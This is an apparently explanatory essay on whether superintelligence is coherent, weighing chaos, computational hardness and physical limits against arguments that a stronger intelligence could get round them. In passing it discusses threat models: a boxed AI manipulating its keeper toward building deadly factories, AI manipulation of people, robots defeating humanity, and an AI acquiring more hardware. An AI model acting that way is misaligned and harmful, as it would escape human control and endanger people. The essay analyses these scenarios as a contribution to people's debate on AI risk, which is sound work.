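# Is superintelligence a coherent concept? Limits to prediction and computation, and whether AI could get round them

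## What superintelligence and intractability mean

A superintelligence usually means a mind or machine that far outdoes people at almost every intellectual task. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much one could achieve, and some doubt that the idea makes sense. The doubters point to limits in the world, such as chaotic motion, problems that take too much computation to solve, and the complexity of human affairs. If these limits stop every intelligence at about the same point, a superintelligence would gain little from its extra ability. Their opponents answer that it would find approximations, exploit structure people have missed, or steer events it could not predict.

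Three stars orbiting one another follow well-known laws, but even a vastly more intelligent system might not be able to predict their paths much further ahead than astronomers can. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses released from rest. They ran each simulation forwards and then backwards to see whether the bodies returned to where they had started. At about the precision of ordinary scientific computing, half of the systems did not. Higher precision reduced the failures very slowly. On the curve fitted to the results, accuracy must improve more than ten billion times to halve the share of failures. The researchers then applied the curve to three black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart and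 with no net rotation. They estimated that up to 5% of such systems would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length, roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which physicists doubt that ordinary notions of distance still apply. The percentage may differ for systems with net rotation or other starting conditions.

Whether the failure matters depends on what one wants to know. Boekholt and colleagues also compared their coarsest runs with their finest. The two could give very different lifetimes for a trio with the same starting point, but across the whole sample a statistical test showed no detectable difference between the two sets of lifetimes. An astronomer can therefore use the coarse runs to estimate how long such trios usually last, though they may be worthless for predicting when one particular trio will break up.

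### Three notions of superintelligence

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes it as an intellect that far surpasses human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), set the bar at "the best human brains" and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Together they give the ordinary sense of the word, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. This standard is relative to people rather than absolute, and "virtually" leaves room for exceptions.

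Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals. The collective form is a change in Bostrom's view, or at least in emphasis. In 1998 he had denied that companies or the scientific community count as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

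The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom nevertheless held that any of the forms could develop the technology to create the others, so all could do the same things in the long run. Wilks (2019), writing for Gresham College, called this an odd conclusion to draw about mere speed. The doubt has some force, since thinking faster in the same way need not produce better thinking.

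*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a much stronger definition. It defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson chose this definition because any limit on such a superintelligence would also apply to every weaker intelligence.

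Another popular notion of superintelligence is a mind that can solve anything. Few writers defend this notion explicitly, but Heninger and Johnson think people often assume that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". Some of the more excited descriptions encourage the assumption. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom called superintelligence the last invention people would ever need to make. Even there, though, he wrote of technologies that are "theoretically possible".

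An argument can refute one of these notions without refuting another. A proof that nothing could solve some particular problem refutes the popular notion. It also limits how well Heninger and Johnson's being could do at that one task. It threatens Bostrom's definition only if such problems make up a large share of the domains people care about.

### Four reasons why a problem may resist solution

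Sometimes the solver lacks information. Nobody can work out the top card of a well-shuffled pack by thought alone, without turning it over. A cleverer player has an advantage only if there are clues, such as a bent corner or a careless shuffle. Weather forecasters have the same problem on a larger scale because, as Sotala notes, they have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary.

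The answer may also take too much computation to find. Suppose a driver has 20 parcels to deliver and wants the shortest route. The map holds all the information needed, but there are about 2.4 billion billion orders in which to visit 20 addresses. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all, and for 25 addresses it would need about 490 million years. Route-planning software does not check every order. These times are for the most obvious method, and a better one may be far faster.

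A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, gives the right answer in every case. One example is whether a computer program will ever finish running. An engineer can often tell for a particular program, but no single procedure can tell for every possible program, however fast the computer is and however long it runs.

Physical resources can run out too. A phone cannot store another film when its memory is full or compute anything when its battery is flat, and larger machines also have limits. Bostrom cites the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a given volume with a given energy can hold. He adds that a civilisation expanding no faster than light could enlarge its territory only as the cube of the elapsed time. Computing power therefore cannot keep doubling at regular intervals forever unless somebody discovers new physics.

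In practice the obstacles occur together. Sotala traces the limits of long-range prediction to uncertain data, uncertain models and limited computing time. The first two are shortages of information, and the third is a shortage of computation. In everyday speech, people call all such problems "intractable", but computer scientists use the word more narrowly. They mean a problem that a computer could solve in principle, but for which the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic machine.

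### Polynomial and exponential cost

"Too fast" has a fairly exact meaning. Let *n* stand for the size of the problem, for instance the number of addresses on the driver's list. A method has polynomial cost if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². It has exponential cost if the number of steps multiplies by a fixed factor every time *n* goes up by one, as 2ⁿ does. At a billion steps a second the two part company quickly:

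| Size *n* | Time for *n*³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware only slightly increases the size of problem that an exponential method can solve. A computer a million times as fast would finish the 2⁸⁰ steps in 38 years, but a problem only 20 units larger would take it 40 million years. If the number of steps grew as *n*³ instead, the same computer could handle problems a hundred times as large as before. In Bostrom's terms, a speed superintelligence that ran a million times as fast, or a collective one whose million members shared the work perfectly, could also handle problems only about 20 units larger if it kept to the same exponential method.

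A better method that needed 2 to the power *n*/2 steps would still take exponential time, but it would solve a problem of size 80 in about 18 minutes. If intelligence can do anything about intractable problems, it will most likely be by finding such methods.

It is hard to know how often better methods exist. For many important problems, including those that computer scientists call NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions one can check quickly), nobody knows a general method that runs in polynomial time. Such statements usually concern the worst case, which is the hardest instance of a given size. An instance is one particular case of a problem, such as one driver's list, and it may be much easier than the worst case.

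### Laplace's intellect and the three-body problem

The idea of a perfect predictor is more than two centuries old. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had explained several stubborn irregularities in the solar system, including a drift in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn with a period of about 900 years. Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, regarded the present state of the universe as the effect of its past and the cause of its future. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyse all these data. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". The essay grew out of a lecture on probability that Laplace gave in 1795. He thought that people need probabilities because the human mind will always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described.

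Astronomers already knew that the motion of even three bodies is hard to predict. The three-body problem is to work out how three particles will move under their mutual gravity, given their starting conditions (Barrow-Green, 1993, *Poincare and the Three Body Problem*). Ordinary formulas solve the problem for two bodies, but no comparable formula exists for three. Newton tried to account for the motion of the Moon, which is pulled by both the Earth and the Sun, but the rate he calculated for the turning of its orbit was about half the observed value. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut found the same discrepancy and considered changing the law of gravity. Two years later he carried his approximation one step further, and most of the discrepancy went away. Between 1750 and the start of the twentieth century, mathematicians and astronomers published more than 800 memoirs on the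 problem.

In 1885 a competition in honour of King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway offered a prize for a series of terms that would give the position of every body at every time. Rågstedt describes what followed in *From Order to Chaos*. Henri Poincaré entered with a study of a simplified case, in which two heavy bodies circle each other and a third, too light to disturb them, moves in the same plane. He claimed to have shown that the motion was stable, and he won. While the memoir was in press, the editor Edvard Phragmén kept asking about steps he could not follow. At the end of November 1889 Poincaré telegraphed to stop the printing. He had assumed that two surfaces traced out by certain orbits join smoothly into one closed surface, which would confine the other orbits. In fact the surfaces can cross, and if they cross once they cross infinitely often, in a mesh so fine that orbits that start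 almost identically can later follow quite different paths. This was the first mathematical description of chaos, and Barrow-Green shows that it entered the memoir only when Poincaré corrected the prize-winning version.

A chaotic system has fixed laws, but small differences at the start grow exponentially. The system's Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Heninger and Johnson use this growth to answer Laplace. Even if exact knowledge of the present would let us predict the future exactly, approximate knowledge doesn't let us predict it even approximately for long, and our knowledge is always approximate because every instrument has finite precision.

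People sometimes call the three-body problem "unsolvable", which blurs two separate difficulties, the amount of computation needed and the lack of exact information about the starting conditions. Between 1907 and 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found a series that gives the motion of three bodies for almost all starting conditions. Rågstedt explains that the series converges too slowly to be of practical use. Computers have largely removed this first difficulty by following the orbits in small steps instead. The second would remain even if Sundman's series converged quickly, because the numbers put into it would still contain errors, which chaos magnifies.

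### Coherence and capability

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether superintelligence is a coherent concept, that is, whether anything could be "more intelligent than any human in virtually every domain". Chaos and limits on computation have little to do with this question. The difficulty is the word "intelligence". Lawrence (2016) complains in *machine learning futures 6* that Bostrom never defines it, though others have proposed formal measures. If intelligence does not come in greater and lesser amounts, the definition fails regardless of any limits set by physics or mathematics.

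The other question is how much a superintelligence could do, which depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small either because people are already almost perfect at the task, as with noughts and crosses, or because the task is so hard that nothing could do it well. They believe that plenty of tasks lie in between. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but argues that this is no evidence that people have come close to them.

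## The case that limits in the world cap any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson say a task has a low ceiling if even a superintelligence could not do it well, and they use chaos theory to show that such tasks exist. Other writers argue from the amount of computation that tasks require.

### Chaos and low ceilings

To do many things well, one has to predict where each possible choice would lead. AI Impacts makes this point on its wiki and also discusses a related argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. Chaotic systems soon become unpredictable, and even pinball is chaotic. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) writes that an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the table's disks in 12 bounces.

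Measuring the starting position more precisely helps, but Heninger and Johnson point out that the gain is only logarithmic. Each further step of foresight requires the starting error to shrink by the same factor again. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a paper for a Florida conference on AI, measured this with a very simple equation. An imaginary object's position each second is the square of its position a second earlier, minus 1.9. Guinn started the object at 0.5 metres, then again one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) further on. The two positions differed by more than 50% after 49 seconds. With a starting error a million times smaller, this took 74 seconds, so each tenfold improvement in accuracy added about four seconds. Even reducing the error to 10⁻³⁵ metres, close to the Planck length, made the forecast only 3.14 times as long. In Guinn's example of the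 three-body problem, the same improvement made the forecast 5.6 times as long.

A cleverer observer cannot always reduce the error. Heninger and Johnson list several sources of uncertainty besides imprecise instruments: computers make small numerical errors, outside forces disturb the system, and a theory may fail in conditions where nobody has tested it. A superintelligence could reduce some of this uncertainty, but it could not remove the quantum uncertainty in the positions and speeds of atoms, which chaos can magnify to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

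Heninger and Johnson conclude that in a chaotic system, extra intelligence improves results less and less. A planner who cannot tell where the options lead has no good way to choose between them. They think this may protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly, and nobody knows how much chaos affects the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how someone would respond to a message, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. Cruder manipulation could still work, since a swindler who writes to a million people does not need to know which of them will reply.

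Chaos might also make it harder to build a superintelligence by copying a human brain into a computer. Such a copy relies on coarse-graining, or describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and omitting fine detail. If single neurons are chaotic, a simplified model of a neuron may not be good enough, and the simulation would have to include proteins. If proteins magnify small errors too, it would have to include atoms.

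Heninger and Johnson expect ample headroom in many other tasks, and they concede that even chaotic systems are partly predictable. In fairly simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion remain predictable, as they did for Boekholt and colleagues' black holes, and a superintelligence might predict them better than people can. In more complicated systems, the statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system starts. Some patterns survive even there, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is spread over large and small motions, and a superintelligence might find others that people have missed. Heninger and Johnson's proof therefore applies only to particular predictions about particular systems, and we cannot use chaos theory to work out how many valuable tasks depend on those predictions.

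### The cost of computation

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that machines more intelligent than people would create still more intelligent ones, in less and less time. In a "hard takeoff", this process produces a godlike intelligence almost at once. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam, first in guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, has argued against a hard takeoff because of the amount of computation it would require. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question resembles estimating the number of alien civilisations, because the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

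Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet simulating molecules is still hard. An exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics, which takes so much computation for more than a few electrons that nobody does it. Approximate methods are faster but may give wrong answers. Even with the fastest and least accurate of them, the work grows with the square of the problem's size, so doubling the size quadruples the work.

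Naam then supposes that designing a mind is also an *N*² problem, and that a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. In his original post, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam concluded that this AI could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The AI can do twice as much work as the team, and the square root of 2 is about 1.4. A successor 1.4 times as intelligent as the team would be 70% as intelligent as the AI. But this cannot be right, because the less intelligent team has already built an AI twice as intelligent as itself.

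Naam's updated post corrects the calculation. Twice the team's work should produce a successor about 1.4 times as intelligent as the AI the team built. The next generation gains about 19%, because the square root of 1.4 is about 1.19, and each later gain is smaller. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the next three generations reach about 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones approach 4 without passing it.

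Naam is right that this is not a takeoff, but the process would end with a mind about four times as intelligent as the entire team that started it, which would surely count as a superintelligence in the ordinary sense. The ceiling also depends on how one sets up the calculation. Naam's figures follow if every generation has the same amount of time and designs its successor from scratch. If each generation could build on earlier work, the same *N*² rule would let intelligence rise by roughly equal steps without a ceiling.

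Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, graphed the growth of intelligence under several assumptions about how the difficulty of designing a mind rises with its intelligence. Takeoff happened only when difficulty rose in proportion to intelligence, or very nearly so. Naam thinks the true relationship could even be exponential, as it is for finding the exact shortest route through a set of stops (the travelling salesman problem). But nobody has measured this relationship, so the comparison with chemistry remains an analogy.

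Naam cites companies as real-world evidence, since he regards them as much more intelligent than a human. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Yet the time that chips take to double in power has stayed roughly constant, so this kind of feedback need not produce runaway improvement. But Intel's processors did not make its engineers more intelligent, whereas an AI that designed a better successor would also be improving the designer.

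Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, makes a looser argument in the Scientific American article *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, which argues against fears that AI will put everybody out of work. In the passage that Gwern quotes, Myhrvold notes that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He says intelligence is also a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, so machines will take over more jobs but plenty will remain for people. This conclusion does not follow from the mathematics, because a problem that is hard for every computer may be hard for people too. Chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of machine success, are computationally hard games, yet machines beat everyone at them.

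Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who rejects the argument from computation, reconstructs its steps more fully than either Naam or Myhrvold:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard, for instance NP-hard.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
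5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

On this argument, an AI that became the best agent would therefore change little. If the same is true of every AI, all of them together would change little too.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the five premises but considers each premise questionable or false. Complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, supports the argument best on the size of problems that can be solved, since much faster hardware lets an exponential-time method solve only slightly larger ones. But it doesn't determine how much a slightly better solution is worth, or what its owner can do with the proceeds.

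Guinn's experiment with chess illustrates both points. Guinn took 100 positions from the middle of games and had the chess program Stockfish examine more and more continuations before choosing a move. Beyond about half a million continuations, each doubling of the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Searching a billion was no more likely to find one of the best moves than searching eight million. Yet Guinn estimates that a player who found a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. A small improvement in performance can therefore bring a large reward, at least in a contest.

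The experiment is also weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. Guinn defined the best moves as those Stockfish chose after searching for about four hours, so the results show how quickly Stockfish reaches the move it would choose after a long search. Guinn reports that AlphaZero, a program based on neural networks, decisively beat Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games. Better play was possible, but Stockfish could not find it just by searching further in the same way.

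### Amodei's limiting factors

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that this would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He asks what else a task needs besides intelligence. For example, an air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a smarter scientist may not help a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow.

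Amodei names five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves, or that it needs to work with:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments on cells and animals take time, and scientists often need the result of one before they can design the next.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system such as the three-body problem, even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
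- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow many changes, and a well-behaved AI would respect some of these constraints even when they were inefficient.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back severely at first, but thinks that over time it "increasingly routes around" them, except for physical laws, which are absolute. An AI could design a bigger particle accelerator to supply the missing data, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. It might also help improve the clinical trial system.

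Amodei's main example is biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress, and that with many more talented researchers such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The gene-editing method CRISPR came from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see how they could use it. "Intrinsic complexity" therefore covers two different obstacles. A precise new tool can help people understand and control the complicated chemistry of a cell, but a better tool extends a forecast of chaotic motion only slightly. Amodei also cites AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Naam had used protein folding as one of his examples to argue that extra computing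 power helps little.

Amodei's figures for biology are his own judgement, and he runs a company that sells AI. Some readers nevertheless thought he expected too little. One commenter on the essay at the forum LessWrong complained that Amodei considers only AIs that are a bit smarter than the best humans and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other factors will still limit what the improved systems can do.

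### Who denies that superintelligence is possible

Guinn comes closest to denying that superintelligence is possible. The paper accepts that machines may have vastly more memory and speed than people, but suggests that their abilities may "only be minimally, if at all, greater" than ours. If so, nothing would meet the ordinary definition of superintelligence. Guinn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and choose actions accordingly, so any limit on prediction is also a limit on intelligence. But the paper's evidence comes from a few chaotic equations and one chess program, which are a small sample of the things people predict and plan.

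Myhrvold denies that machines will match people at everything in the foreseeable future, but his claim is more about the next few decades than about what is possible. The others argue only that there are limits. Heninger and Johnson assume that a superintelligence may exist and ask what it could not do. Naam writes that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents digital minds from reasoning as well as humans or better, though he doubted that anyone would build them soon. Amodei thought that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could arrive as early as 2026, and the limits he describes are on how quickly it could change the world.

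## The case that a stronger intelligence gets round the limits

People who expect a great deal from superintelligence argue that chaos and computational hardness limit every intelligence, so these limits do not by themselves imply that the gap between a person and a superintelligence is small. Similarly, the fact that no runner will ever finish a marathon in one minute does not mean that a champion will finish only slightly ahead of a beginner.

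Gwern illustrates this with a parable about two nematode worms, each with 302 neurons. One suggests that a creature with many more neurons might be far more capable. The other replies that the best route through a maze gets exponentially harder to find as the maze grows, so extra neurons would be nearly useless. The first worm answers that this is a fact about mazes, and that one maze-solver might still be a hundred times faster than another. A week later, builders flatten the worms' manure heap to put up houses. The parable shows what is wrong with the sceptical worm's reasoning, but it doesn't show that people, like worms, are far from the limit. We know this about worms because people can do so much that worms can't, but we have no more capable being to compare people with.

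### Does the argument from chaos prove too much?

According to the argument from chaos, a superintelligence could not plan well because planning requires prediction, and nobody can predict the world's many chaotic systems for long. One reply is that this reasoning applies to any planner, so it would also show that people cannot plan, yet people have travelled to the Moon and survived in Antarctica.

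People cope with limits to prediction partly by avoiding what they cannot predict. In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay, one person points out that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can still control it. Another says we should ask a superintelligence for a plan that does not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

AI Impacts makes a narrower argument. It objects to stories in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because the chain would pass through chaotic systems whose behaviour no intelligence could predict. The "proves too much" reply doesn't work against this argument, since people can't carry out such plans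 either. But the argument doesn't rule out a superintelligence that makes shorter plans and corrects them as it goes.

The exchange leaves open how much regularity in the world people have not yet found. If we have already found nearly every pattern that anyone could exploit, a stronger intelligence would have little left to work with. But a sceptic who believes this has to explain why human science should keep advancing, as most people expect it to.

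Neither side has measured how much regularity remains to be found, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Physicists can measure the Lyapunov time of a particular system, but a failed search for a pattern does not show whether the pattern is absent or the searchers missed it. Nor does anyone have a list of the tasks people value and the best possible performance on each. Gwern says that deriving a limit on AI from computational resources would require tracing how better algorithms improve performance over a range of tasks, how this brings in more resources, and what economic or military results follow. An optimist would have to do the same work to quantify how much improvement is possible.

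*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* objects that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a "cornucopia" of new ideas without asking whether the ideas are there to be found. The best evidence against this objection is the human record. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that brains designed for chipping handaxes also invented nuclear reactors, which suggests that one general ability works on many problems. The world has therefore contained plenty of patterns for brains like ours to find, though this doesn't show how many remain for better ones.

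### Evidence from human experts

Sotala looks in research on human expertise for signs that there is room to improve on human ability. Experts seldom work through every option, because practice and feedback have taught them which few features of a situation matter and what usually follows. In one case, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about.

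In unfamiliar situations, experts run simulations in their heads, which tend to include only about three causes and six steps, perhaps because people can hold so little in mind at once. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables, but Sotala expects that combining many kinds of model in one simulation would take much more memory and computing power than present models use.

A forecasting tournament gives some idea of how useful better simulation is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to predict events, such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a certain date. The best of them, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and a random guesser 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first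 year and the others 0.37. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala infers that they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. If so, looking further ahead did not require an exponential increase in effort. But Sotala notes, citing a book that Tetlock co-wrote, that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. The 300-day results do not show whether a better forecaster could extend that limit.

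Sotala also argues that a subject's predictability depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasters mostly guessed until they learned from meteorological theory what to look for. An AI that found subtle patterns in huge amounts of data might likewise learn to predict subjects that now seem unpredictable. It might still fail to foresee a surprise like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Sotala thinks it could predict the consequences better than anyone else afterwards.

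Past some level, extra intelligence probably helps much less with a task, though Sotala admits that nobody knows where that level is. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a body can supply, and it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these constraints allow. This is a good reason to doubt that people are at the limit, but we can't use it to estimate how far away the limit is.

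Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for every possibility. An AI could still adapt to events faster and better than people do, much as a strong player beats a novice without being able to work out the whole game from the first move.

### Better heuristics and more computing power

The argument from computation also infers from a limit on everyone that the gap between solvers must be small. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the conjecture known as P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. If the conjecture is true, it limits every ordinary computer and plausibly the human brain too, so it doesn't tell us how much better one could be than the other. Aaronson wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving every such problem quickly. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better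 than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works but isn't guaranteed to. Chess and Go support his point, since machines beat every human player without playing perfectly.

*10 quick takes about AGI* explains that a theorem about hardness rules out a fast method that works for every instance of a problem. Somebody may still solve a particular instance by spotting a pattern in it or accepting an approximate answer, or may find a way to avoid the problem. Gwern gives the example of the United States' National Security Agency. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency had many ways round encryption that needed no mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the post and planting bugs in them.

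A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* replies that approximations introduce uncertainty, which accumulates. The arithmetic supports this. If each step of a plan has a 95% chance of working, a 20-step plan works 36% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% makes the 20-step plan work 82% of the time, but a 200-step plan would still work only 13% of the time. Better heuristics therefore allow longer plans, but not indefinitely long ones. Another participant answers that a superintelligence need not get everything right the first time, because it could experiment and would need far fewer attempts than a person. That is a good answer if failures do little harm, but not if the first one alerts an opponent.

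Gwern adds that complexity theory leaves out constant factors, the fixed multiples in a program's running time that depend on things like code quality and the type of chip. Improving them can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. Such a speedup helps a polynomial method far more than an exponential one, so it can create a wide gap between two solvers on some problems and hardly any on others.

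A powerful AI could also get more computers. Naam calculated that intelligence would level off at four times the original team's, assuming every generation had the same amount of computation. Gwern sees no reason for an AI to accept that limit. Under Naam's *N*² rule, four times as much computation would produce a mind twice as intelligent, and a million times as much would produce one a thousand times as intelligent. If the difficulty rose exponentially, each doubling of computation would add only a fixed amount of intelligence. In both cases, intelligence could exceed four times the original team's, but how far would depend on how much hardware the AI could get.

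Gwern thinks animals show that adding neurons can have enormous consequences even when the returns diminish. A cat has 760 million neurons, nearly 11 times as many as a mouse, yet it does not seem 11 times as clever. People have 86 billion, more than a hundred times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but people went to the Moon and remade much of the Earth. Neuron counts are a crude guide to intelligence, because elephants have about three times as many as people. Gwern attributes the elephant's higher count to the size of the body its brain has to run.

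### Small advantages and repeated contests

The sceptics' argument also assumes that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward. This is often false in competitions. In a race, for example, a runner can take the whole prize by finishing a fraction of a second ahead. Gwern mentions shipping companies, which keep a few per cent of their revenue as profit. If that share is 3%, cutting costs by 1% raises profit by about a third.

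Chess ratings allow a more exact calculation. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, probably the top-rated program in 2016, at 3358. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of about 0.94. If we ignore draws, Komodo has a probability *p* = 0.94 of winning each game. To win a five-game match it must win at least three, and the probability of this is

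*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² ≈ 0.998.

Carlsen would win about one game in 17 but only one match in 500. Allowing for draws would not improve his chances, because if Komodo's expected score stays the same, more draws mean fewer wins for Carlsen. The rating gap is approximate because people and programs mostly play in separate competitions.

An advantage of 94% to 6% is already large. Repetition turns small advantages into reliable victories, but it may take many games. A player who wins 55% of games would win a five-game match only 59% of the time, and a 101-game match about 84% of the time.

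A small advantage can become large if it compounds, because each gain helps to produce the next. A firm that gains 1% a year on a rival that starts out the same size will be 2.7 times as large as the rival after a century. Gains can also multiply across the stages of a process, in which case doing each of ten stages 10% better makes the output 2.6 times as large. Gwern uses such cases to reject the premise that slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run. These cases show that the premise can fail, but gains do not always compound. As Amodei's limiting factors suggest, a laboratory that designs experiments faster gains little if it still has to wait for its cells to grow.

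Success in a contest is also weak evidence of how much better the winner is at the task itself. Sotala cites a long study of gifted young people in the United States. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 3% of the highest-scoring quarter later won tenure at one of the country's top 50 universities, compared with 0.4% of the lowest-scoring quarter. Extra ability evidently still helped, even within the top 1%. But these universities have few tenured posts, so a modest difference in the quality of research could produce a large difference in the chance of getting one.

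Chess may also be a misleading model because, as *Davidmanheim's Shortform* notes, superhuman chess is still chess, and people can mostly follow what the machine is doing. The advantage of extra intelligence seems to depend on the domain, and in some contests there is none. For example, someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will do equally well, on average, against a child and against a superintelligence.

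A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay uses a similar idea to argue that weaker opponents can defend themselves by watching events closely, quickly undoing what a stronger intelligence has done, and basing some decisions on random numbers that it cannot predict. This is perhaps the best reply to the argument from relative advantage, because it doesn't depend on the gap in intelligence being small. The defence works only if the weaker side notices what is happening in time and knows which decisions to randomise, since random choices can be much worse than deliberate ones, as they would be in chess.

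### Many copies

An AI might change the world without being better than people at any hard problem. To produce one world-class Go player, a society has to draw on millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more, whereas anyone with AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. Gwern therefore doubts that AI's effects would be small even if each copy had only human abilities. *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* also raises the possibility that an AI that gained little from improving itself could still spread across a huge number of processors.

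A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagines an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, all working together at 100 times human speed and controlling trillions of robot bodies. It would not be omniscient, but it would leave no doubt that AI can be far more capable than humans. The commenter thinks Heninger and Johnson should have separated the question of whether AI can be omniscient from the question of whether it can far surpass humans.

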